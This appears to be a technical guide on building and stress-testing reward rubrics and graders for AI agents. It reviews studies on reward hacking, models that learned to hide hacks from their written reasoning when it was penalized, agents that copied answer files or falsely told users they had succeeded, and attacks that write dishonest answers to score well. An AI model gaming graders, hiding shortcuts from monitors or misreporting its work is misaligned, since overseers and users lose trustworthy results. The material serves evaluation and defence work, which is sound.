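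An error in the rubric is worse than an error by the judge because it affects every rollout. If the person who wrote the rubric copied the balance from the draft accounts, averaging the criteria takes 5% off the score of each correct memo. A gate on that balance gives every correct memo zero, so only memos that used the draft score above zero, and training teaches the agent to prefer the wrong file.

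Even a gate that makes no errors can leave training with too little signal, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all score zero. If each rollout has a 5% chance of passing the gates, 44% of groups of sixteen will contain no pass. At 1%, the figure is 85%. Adding gates quickly lowers a rollout's chance of passing, because it has to pass all of them. Meta's all-or-nothing reward is the extreme case because it treats every criterion as a gate.

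Lv and colleagues tested a milder kind of gate in training. They observe that some criteria only make sense if others hold. For instance, a memo should get credit for explaining what a loan breach means for repayment only if it identifies the right breach. A flat sum gives that credit regardless. Their "hard gating" removes the credit for the dependent criterion when its prerequisite fails, but leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

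Their own method, GEAR, reduces the credit instead of removing it. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted verdict $q$ is

$$q = p \times \left[\,q_{\text{pre}} + (1 - q_{\text{pre}})\,\lambda\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the judge's verdict on the criterion itself, $q_{\text{pre}}$ is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit kept if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose the judge gives the explanation 0.9 but puts the probability that the memo names the right breach at only 0.3. With a strong prerequisite, the explanation counts for 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A flat sum would count it as 0.9, and a hard gate with a cutoff of 0.5 would count it as 0.

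The method sets $\lambda$ to zero where a criterion applies only under some condition. This is another way to handle a blank page. If "every figure has support" counts only when the memo contains figures, a blank page earns no credit for it.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal work. The table shows average scores over three training runs.

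| Model and rule | HealthBench (500 prompts) | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flat sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

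Hard gating did worse than the flat sum in all six comparisons. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when judges are noisy, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, though the loss of partial credit could also explain the worse results. The models wrote single responses, so the results are weak evidence about gates that rely on a reliable code check at the end of a long agent run. They are still a good reason not to make a criterion a gate just because it is important. The verdict on that criterion also has to be reliable, and for training, some rollouts have to pass. A developer could reasonably use strict gates to report a benchmark result and a softer rule to train on the same tasks.

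### Rubrics that mostly reward content

The weights in a rubric also affect what kind of work the model learns to produce. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that penalized faults, by requiring the judge to check whether a claim was true or something was absent, carried only 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fit neither group. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on the first group and 22.5% on the second.

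The imbalance exists because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list all the ways an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with rubrics of this kind, using a fairly strong judge. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

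| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were on average 2.8 times as long, and they covered more of each topic but got more of it wrong. Judge errors can't explain much of the disagreement, since the same judges made both of the conflicting assessments. Training with a weaker judge more than doubled the decline in overall quality, so a better judge helped but didn't solve the problem.

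The judges without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions probably sharpened the contrast. They are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the habit that the rubric encouraged. No doctors compared the answers, so the result shows only that the two standards conflict, and most readers would probably prefer the one that emphasizes accuracy.

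The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational. During training, the share of content items that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With the weights applied, content added about 13 points and faults subtracted about 0.2, so the deterioration barely lowered the reward. Answers that satisfied more content items also tended to be longer and to make more claims. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on rebalanced rubrics, which would settle the matter, and they ran each configuration only once. They also studied single written answers. An agent whose work has to run, or whose figures a script can check, can gain less by adding material.

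Moving more weight to the fault items would again reward blank answers. If those items carried half the total, a blank answer would score 0.5 because it avoids every fault. A developer who wants heavier penalties therefore also needs either a gate that requires a real attempt or a rule that applies the fault items only to work with enough content to judge.

### When the environment stops the agent

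Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in a shopping cart. The agent finds the product, but the site requires a login and the user hasn't provided a password. Any single score would be unfair to the user or the agent, because full marks would ignore the empty cart and zero would rate the agent the same as one that never found the product.

Microsoft's Universal Verifier avoids the choice by scoring process and outcome separately. The agent at the login wall gets full marks for process but fails on outcome, which is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

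The process score penalizes the agent only for what it could control. Rosset and colleagues treat login walls, discontinued products, sold-out dates and searches with no matching result as outside the agent's control. The score does penalize choosing the wrong product, ignoring an available filter, making up information and giving up after one failed attempt. Without that last penalty, an agent could earn full marks by stopping at the first obstacle.

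Scoring the outcome also requires judgment. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users who ask for a table through a particular booking site mainly want the table, and would accept it if the agent used another site. They also assume that most users would accept $5.95 rounded to $6. Some users would disagree, and a developer whose users care about the booking site should state that in the task.

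Training on an outcome score alone is risky, as the login wall example shows. An agent that stops and reports the problem gets zero. If it falsely claims to have added the product, it gets zero when the judge checks and 1 when the judge accepts the claim, so lying has the higher expected reward as long as the judge is sometimes fooled. A process score reverses this by rewarding the honest stop and penalizing the false claim. But a process score alone can reward an agent for working competently toward something the user didn't want. Averaging the two scores would again let a high one offset a low one, so it is better to report them separately.

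The Universal Verifier counts the unrequested side effects it finds in its extra pass against both the outcome and process scores. If an agent buys a laptop and adds a warranty the user didn't ask for, the outcome almost always fails, because the user now has to cancel the warranty. The process score drops only partially, depending on how serious the action was.

In the loan example, the agent might write a perfect memo but overwrite the audited accounts while adding up the bank statements. It would still meet all four original criteria, and a grader that read only the memo would give it 1.00.

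### Scoring each step

With one process score for the whole trajectory, the training algorithm still has to assign credit among several hundred steps. This is hardest early in training, when hardly any attempts succeed. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on several multi-step tasks. It failed in 96.5% of rollouts, and 85.6% of the rollout groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a frontier model found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in failed trajectories, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

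TRCA, short for transition-wise rubric credit assignment, scores every step by what it changed. The rubric has three kinds of item:

- Evidence items reward a step that reveals something relevant to the task.
- Execution items reward a step that completes part of the task.
- Invalidity items penalize a step that the environment can't carry out.

A language model writes the rubric items for each type of task before training starts. The grader then uses the environment's response to decide whether a step meets them, which saves the compute needed to call a judge model.

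From these verdicts the method calculates two rewards for each step. The foundational reward, $F$, adds up all the credits and penalties for that step. The breakthrough reward, $B$, counts a positive item only the first time the agent satisfies it. The default mixture is

$$r = 0.2\,F + 0.8\,B$$

Suppose finding the audited accounts is worth 0.25. The first time the agent opens them, both parts equal 0.25 and the step scores 0.25. If it opens them again, $B$ is zero and the step scores 0.05. Before the later adjustments, five pointless rereadings therefore add as much to the score as finding the accounts once.

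The algorithm adds later rewards to each step's own reward, discounting distant ones, and compares the total with the totals for steps taken from similar situations in other rollouts. It also keeps the usual comparison between whole trajectories. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. GiGPO is the most informative comparison because it also compares steps from similar situations but has no rubric. GraphGPO assigns credit to steps according to how they connect to successful endings.

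| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

TRCA's gains over GiGPO are large on WebShop, at 13.4 and 11.0 points, and smaller on ALFWorld. Its lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is too small to mean much, since results varied by more than that across the three training runs. On questions that required web searches, a 3B model trained with TRCA averaged 45.4%, compared with 43.5% for the best alternative. TRCA also learned faster, reaching 69.2% success on one kind of household task after 3,840 trajectories, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

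Using only the breakthrough reward lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%. This doesn't prove that rewarding repeated evidence helps, because removing the foundational reward also removes the penalties for invalid actions. Testing a version that keeps those penalties but rewards each discovery only once would separate the two explanations.

All of these tasks have a clear final answer and an environment that responds predictably to each action. A program can detect that the agent has picked up the mug, but it can't easily determine that rereading the loan agreement led the agent to notice the breach. For work like the memo, somebody would need to write step criteria that a judge can apply, and the judge's errors would then affect the reward at every step.

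### Keeping the written reasoning out of the reward

If a developer keeps the agent's written reasoning, it may show problems that aren't visible in the finished work, such as a shortcut or a correct figure taken from the wrong file. This can make it seem like the best evidence for a process score, but once the reward depends on the reasoning, the model can raise its score by changing what it writes there without changing its behavior.

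Google saw this happen by accident in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. A penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

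If the features track the number of hacks, a run that started with 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent, would end with roughly 126, about 46 of them silent. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would see a big improvement, even though the behavior got worse.

In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty removed those mentions from the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, which can grow during training for other reasons.

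This can happen even when no criterion mentions the reasoning. If a judge reads the whole trajectory while applying an ordinary penalty for hardcoding, it will catch agents that mention hardcoding in their reasoning more often than agents that hardcode silently, so training favors the silent ones. The safe arrangement is to hide the reasoning from the judge when it calculates the reward, and to base process criteria on actions and tool outputs.

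Without the reasoning, the judge will miss some shortcuts. Developers can still read the reasoning without using it in the reward, for example to find an exposed answer file and remove it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as useful but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

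The analyst may rely on messages to the user, however, so a rubric should penalize any claim in them that the trajectory contradicts.

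## Testing a rubric with deliberately bad work

Developers usually check a new grader by confirming that it gives full marks to a reference answer, a finished piece of work that an expert wrote or approved. If the reference memo on the loan scores 0.8, some criterion requires something the expert left out, or a code check is broken. This test finds such false fails, but it can't find false passes, because a program that printed 1.0 for every file would also pass. To learn whether a grader catches bad work, the developer has to give it work with known faults.

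### One wrong number in 38 documents

The data company Scale did this with graders for office tasks in finance, law, engineering and other fields. Coding models had written 603 code checkers, and all 603 gave the reference answers 1.0. For 38 tasks, the researchers then corrupted the most important number in the finished document, which is the kind of error that makes a document useless to the client. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document, according to Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*

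Of the 38, 25 still gave a perfect score. The other 13 marked the relevant item wrong, but the weighted average diluted the penalty, so the total score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

The 25 checkers that missed the error are more worrying than the headline result of zero. The 13 that detected it only average their items, so they can't fail a document outright. A gate that fails any document with a wrong key number would fix them. The 25 would also need a new check, because their code either never checks that number or accepts a wrong value for it. Shi and colleagues recommend putting gates on core facts and corrupting key values as a routine test of any model-generated checker.

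All the checkers came from one company's process, and the test used one kind of error, but the result is still too lopsided to be bad luck. If even a tenth of such checkers rejected corrupted documents, there would be only about a 2% chance that none of the 38 sampled would do so.

Agreement between graders can also hide false passes. Scale's code checkers and its language model judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. This suggests that false fails were rare, but any item that both wrongly passed counted as agreement.

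A corruption test on a judge also needs several runs. When Scale gave its production judge three identical copies of one output, it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. With that much variation, a drop of 0.1 after a corruption could easily be noise.

### A battery of six submissions

A memo with a corrupted number is one of several bad submissions that are easy to make. The table shows how six test submissions would score on the original four-criterion rubric for the loan memo, assuming that the correct conclusion is that the company can't repay the loan in March and that a code check searches for the exact cash balance.

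| Submission | Score | What the score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A blank template with headings | 0.29 | The rubric pays for avoiding faults even when there is no work |
| The analyst's request, copied into the memo | 0.29 | Copying earns nothing extra here; a higher score would mean that some criterion matches words from the request |
| An unlabelled list of every number in the folder | 0.64 | The cash check finds the right number without checking what the memo uses it for |
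| A copy of the reference memo | 1.00 | The grader can't tell analysis from copying by looking at the memo |
| A polished memo that says the company can repay | 1.00 | No criterion checks the conclusion |
| A correct memo that rounds the cash balance | 0.64 | The cash check is too rigid |

The polished memo is the most serious failure, since a bank could lose the whole loan by following it. Requiring the first paragraph to say whether the company can repay in full doesn't help, because a wrong "yes" meets that requirement. The criterion has to state the correct answer: "The first paragraph says that the company cannot repay the loan in full in March."

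The number list and the rounded memo get the same score, so training would treat them as equally good. Accepting sensible rounding raises the correct memo's score to 1.00, and requiring a label beside the balance lowers the list's to 0.29. The rubric's author should make both changes and rerun the whole battery of tests, because a fix that blocks one bad submission can easily start rejecting good work.

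Similar gaps exist in real graders. Shi and colleagues describe checks that give 1.0 to a dump of numbers with no table or labels, and others that reward an agent for copying the prompt into its document. Blank templates and unedited original files can score over 80%. Graders can also be too strict. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds by a slightly different route, or with slightly different timing, scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried.

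The result for the copied reference answer is harder to interpret than the others. A copy of a correct memo is also correct, so full marks don't necessarily mean that a criterion is wrong. They are a problem when the task asks for work that the grader never checks. Shi and colleagues describe a task that required cleaning up disorganized data and presenting the results in a spreadsheet, a written report and slides. The grader gave most of its points for files that matched the expected ones, so copying the expected values could earn a high score without any cleaning. It also awarded points for the same figures up to three times, once for each document.

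Scale now recalculates the results from the files the agent submitted, merges the repeated criteria and uses the reference only as a secondary check. A developer could test such a fix by changing a few input rows so that the correct totals change, then submitting a copy of the old reference. If the grader still gave it full marks, it would be comparing files without checking the analysis.

### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

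A fixed battery only tests for failures that somebody thought of. A more demanding test shows the rubric to a capable model and asks for a bad answer that will score well. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, did this with 169 tasks whose questions have no honest answer of the kind they demand. Each task has a small set of documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. It also has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make. The test has four stages:

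1. A language model reads the question and the documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score the attack and an honest answer prepared in advance, without knowing which is which.
4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attack violates the certificate.

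The attacker has exploited the rubric if its answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents contained no trials of prevention, so no such number could be derived from them. The generated rubric nevertheless gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no probability of benefit. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence gave no estimate, scored 36.

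The table gives results for some of the eleven models that wrote rubrics. The 45 hard tasks are those where the attacker had already exploited the rubrics of at least two of three reference models, so the rates on them are high by design.

| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
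| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| One generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |
| Rubrics built from the certificates | not tested | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better on the hard tasks than the generic one, which rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalizes hedging. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can help the attacker, because an instruction such as "state the threshold" reveals exactly which unsupported claim to make. This complicates the usual advice to make criteria specific, since a specific criterion is only as good as the fact in it, and here the documents did not contain the fact.

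The zero for certificate-based rubrics is less impressive than it looks, because the criteria and the classification of attacks as dishonest came from the same certificate. But it does show that a judge can successfully apply a sound rubric to these tasks, so the failures in the other rows come largely from the rubrics.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The rate on hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. The outcome also varied between drafts. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker exploited some but not all of them on 27 of the 45 tasks. A developer therefore has to test the particular rubric that will supply the reward, because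 a model with a good average can still write an exploitable one.

The absolute rates are much less certain than they look in the table. In a separate run on the hard tasks, the researchers kept Opus 5's rubrics, the attacks and the judge's scores fixed and changed only the model that checked the certificates. Opus 5 found exploitation in 15 of 45 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. One of the researchers had checked 40 of Opus 5's verdicts by hand and agreed with 38, but that sample is too small to show which model is right about the disputed attacks. The 8% to 26% range is useful for comparing rubric writers under one checker, but even their ranking might change under another.

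The benchmark also includes 48 answerable questions, so that a rubric can't score well just by rewarding refusals. On these questions, rubrics from three Claude models always ranked the correct answer above two answers written in advance, a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. The generic rubric passed the same check on the 36 hardest of these questions, even though the attacker exploited it 64% of the time elsewhere. Prepared bad answers can therefore expose a very poor rubric, but a rubric that passes this check may still be vulnerable to attack.

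These were single written answers based on a few documents, but the same problem can easily arise in an agent's work. If the damaged spreadsheet in the loan folder held the only cash forecast for March, an honest agent might have to write that it can't tell from the files whether the company can repay. A criterion that requires a yes or no would then reward a guess. A useful seventh test for the battery would be to remove an essential file and score a memo that honestly reports the gap.

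### Finding and repairing gaps before training

A developer can use a successful attack to improve the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this by attacking and repairing each rubric before training begins. One example in the paper is a question about the capital of France. The first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

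In each round of RubricArmor, an attacker writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion and names the defect it planted. The attack counts only if a language model grading with the rubric gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision if the bad response now scores below full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the new criteria catch the defect and preserve the valid parts of the old ones. The process runs for up to seven rounds and can stop sooner after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

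Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. A rubric got a pair right if it gave the better response the higher score. A tie earned half credit, so guessing would score 50%.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model writes it directly from the question | 70.11% |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no bad response | 71.69% |
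| The attacker writes responses that satisfy the rubric, without planting defects | 72.80% |
| ChasingTail, the best competing method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The two partial versions show why the method needs a concrete bad response. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric added only 1.6 points, and on one set of difficult chat questions it scored 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for no repair. Yang and colleagues think repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalize valid answers. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to keep a valid but unexpected solution in the battery.

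The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. How much a rubric improved depended on the model that wrote it. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmark suites, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose original rubrics were already at 85.4%.

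The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 real chat queries, using the different rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for ChasingTail. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor raised the rate from 40.0% to 42.4%, and the best competing method reached 42.2%.

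Better results after correcting for length are a good sign, because longer answers are a common way to game a rubric. Yang and colleagues call them indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A more direct test would be to give the repaired rubrics to a new attacker and count how often it succeeds, as in the ImpossibleRubrics test. The method also leaves a gap in the rubric open if its quality judge can't recognize the defect, because the attack then doesn't count. This is a bigger concern for agents than for the chat answers in this study, because an agent's fault may be an overwritten file or a document it never read.

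### How FrontierCode's maintainers attack their own criteria

FrontierCode relies on people for much of this work. Maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks, and each spent more than 40 hours per task. Lu and colleagues describe a review that starts with the maintainer auditing every rubric item and recording the reason for it.

The maintainer then writes what Cognition calls a hack report. For this, they act as a lazy or adversarial programmer and try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for other ways to cheat. The maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid.

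The maintainer then has to calibrate the rubric by writing four distinct solutions that target different scores between 0 and 100%. Without this step, a rubric might separate broken code from working code but give a mediocre patch and an excellent one the same score.

An experienced lead reviews each task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher does a final review with the lead and the maintainer. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Any reviewer can send a task back, and most tasks go through several revisions.

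Some tasks also use a tool called mutagent, which has a language model adapt the reference tests or the application code to details of the agent's solution, such as function names and error wording. This helps avoid false fails, where a correct solution fails only because a function has a different name. It also creates some risk of false passes, since a careless adaptation could remove what a test was meant to check.

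Cognition's main accuracy claim is hard to assess. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. Elsewhere in the same announcement, they instead claim 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", a different measure that includes both false passes and false fails. The evidence for both claims is an analysis of agent trajectories, but they don't say how many trajectories Cognition examined or who decided which verdicts were wrong.

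SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Investigator agents, with a human making the final decision, judged 200 broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that covered too little and could pass incomplete work. Most of the remaining faults, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements, would fail good work. FrontierCode's process addresses both kinds of fault, and 40 hours of expert work per task very likely produces better grading than tests collected automatically from old code changes. But the 81% figure can't be relied on until a sample is published.

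In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode with tasks from 55% more repositories. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than version 1.1's. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also reports 43% more blocking criteria and a new emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

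More blockers make superficial fixes less likely to pass, but they also give the grader more chances to reject a good patch. If each blocker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a patch, going from five blockers to seven raises the share of flawless patches that score zero from 23% to 30%. This makes the audits behind the criteria more important, and Cognition says it made them stricter. The reference solution now differs from the change the project originally accepted in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version, and reviewers often found subtle edge cases in the original changes. One auditing agent found a security vulnerability in a project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Reference answers therefore need testing too, even when experts have approved them and thousands of people use them.

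Scores fell and spread out between versions 1.1 and 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The wider gap makes it easier to rank models, but the tasks, their size and the criteria all changed together, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from stricter grading.

### A weak rubric is not proof of a cheating agent

A successful attack proves that a rubric can be gamed, but the developer has to check an agent's trajectory to determine whether that agent gamed it.

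In one of Scale's tasks, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It skipped the analysis, opened the expected answer file with a text-extraction tool and copied the answers word for word. The reports passed, and even a flawless rubric for them could have passed them, because their contents were correct. The command that opened the answer file was the evidence of cheating. The remedy was to flag the run and keep such files where agents can't access them. NIST calls this solution contamination, which covers any case where an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test imitates.

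Rubrics that a determined attacker can exploit may still work well on ordinary answers. In a small experiment without an attacker, Qin and colleagues had a model answer 18 of their hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubrics. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the generated rubric never gave its top score to a dishonest one. On the other five, all the answers were dishonest, so no rubric could have picked an honest one. Training is a harsher test, because it keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score.

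An agent can also try to cheat when there is nothing to exploit. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answers to difficult coding problems, even though the environment was built so that the answers couldn't leak. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed these attempts.

When an agent exploits the rubric's wording, the cause is harder to identify than when it steals an answer file. If an agent pads a report with twenty bullet points, the trajectory may not show whether the rubric encouraged the padding or the model would have written that way anyway. Changing the criterion and training again can help distinguish the two. This helped in Meta's experiments, where self-praise came back when the researchers removed the criteria against it.

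A developer who repairs a weak criterion needs to rescore every rollout for that task, including the honest ones, because any of them may have benefited from the weakness. If one agent instead copied an answer file, only that run loses credit, and the criteria can stay as they are.

Somebody should read the run before taking that credit away. NIST cautions that its published counts show what its current transcript-analysis tool detected and are not absolute claims about how a model behaves. Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, reports that the pipeline of the security company Endor Labs flagged seven of the agent's runs for possible cheating, and that an inspection cleared all seven.

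## How the grader finds evidence in a long trajectory

The verdict on a criterion often depends on a tiny part of the trajectory. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted the results by price, and a human annotator at first thought the search was sound. But a screenshot of the filtered results showed a cheaper car than the one the agent chose. A grader has to find that screenshot among dozens or hundreds and notice the listing.

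The agent's closing message is much quicker to read than the full trajectory, but it may be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs on customer-service tasks, where a database shows whether the agent changed a booking or issued a refund. In 36% of the failures, the last message claimed success. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

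Advani also tested five language models as judges. Even with the whole conversation, they were little better than chance at telling these false claims from real successes. Confident wording made them more likely to consider a task complete, whatever the database showed. Removing the closing message or giving the judge the full task specification helped only slightly. All five models are now old, but the results suggest that a judge may fail to use evidence in its input.

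Judges can do better when the faults are simple. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A small judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. Advani's judges gained almost nothing from a similar instruction, perhaps because an agent's own mistakes are harder to spot than a planted fault in a scripted environment.

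### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Shi and colleagues at Scale start with a rubric written by professionals and turn every criterion that code can check accurately into code, because confident wording has no effect on a code check. They leave the rest to a judge, which fails in different ways than code does.

| | Code check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Suits | Exact values, counts, file formats, software tests, database changes | Meaning, reasoning, layout, equivalent answers in different words |
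| Typical false fail | Good work in a form the programmer didn't expect | Good work whose evidence the judge misread or never received |
| Typical false pass | A fault the code doesn't look for | A claim the judge couldn't verify |
| Same verdict on identical input | Yes | Not always |
| Cost | Very low | One or more model calls |

In the loan example, code can compare the audited accounts before and after the run, which would catch an agent that overwrote them. For the criterion about unsupported figures, code can look for each figure on the page the memo cites, and a judge can examine only those that code can't match, such as a total from the agent's own script.

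A code check can also be too coarse. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. The stronger model may have made a mistake, but the score doesn't show how much of the work it got right.

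Developers disagree about how much authority to give the judge. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of test websites for agents, code alone decides the result. Depending on the task, it checks the facts in the answer, the pages visited, the final state of the browser and the exact changes to the database. A judge agent then audits the run for things like equivalent meaning and the order of steps, but it can't change the result. *AutoGym* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, gives judges more authority. Code scores the outcomes that have fixed rules, one judge assesses the process, and another compares the answer with the known solution. A third judge combines their findings into a reward and labels environment failures separately so that the agent isn't blamed for them.

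The WebHarbor arrangement prevents persuasive text from affecting the score, but if the code rejects a correct answer, the rejection stands. It suits tasks whose results are mostly database changes, unlike the loan memo task.

### The Universal Verifier's procedure

For the criteria that need a judge, the grader has to select what the judge sees. The Universal Verifier does this for trajectories that consist largely of screenshots. It works as follows:

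1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone. It then gives them provisional scores using only the text record of the agent's actions.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. Each call covers one screenshot and all the criteria, and the calls run in parallel.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots.
4. A model examines the selected screenshots and writes down what each one shows about the criterion.
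5. The verifier uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.
6. A model rescores the whole rubric with the visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
7. The pass for unrequested side effects completes the process score.
8. A separate call produces the outcome score.

The verifier then labels each failure and records the step where it happened. Developers can run steps 6 to 8 several times and take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

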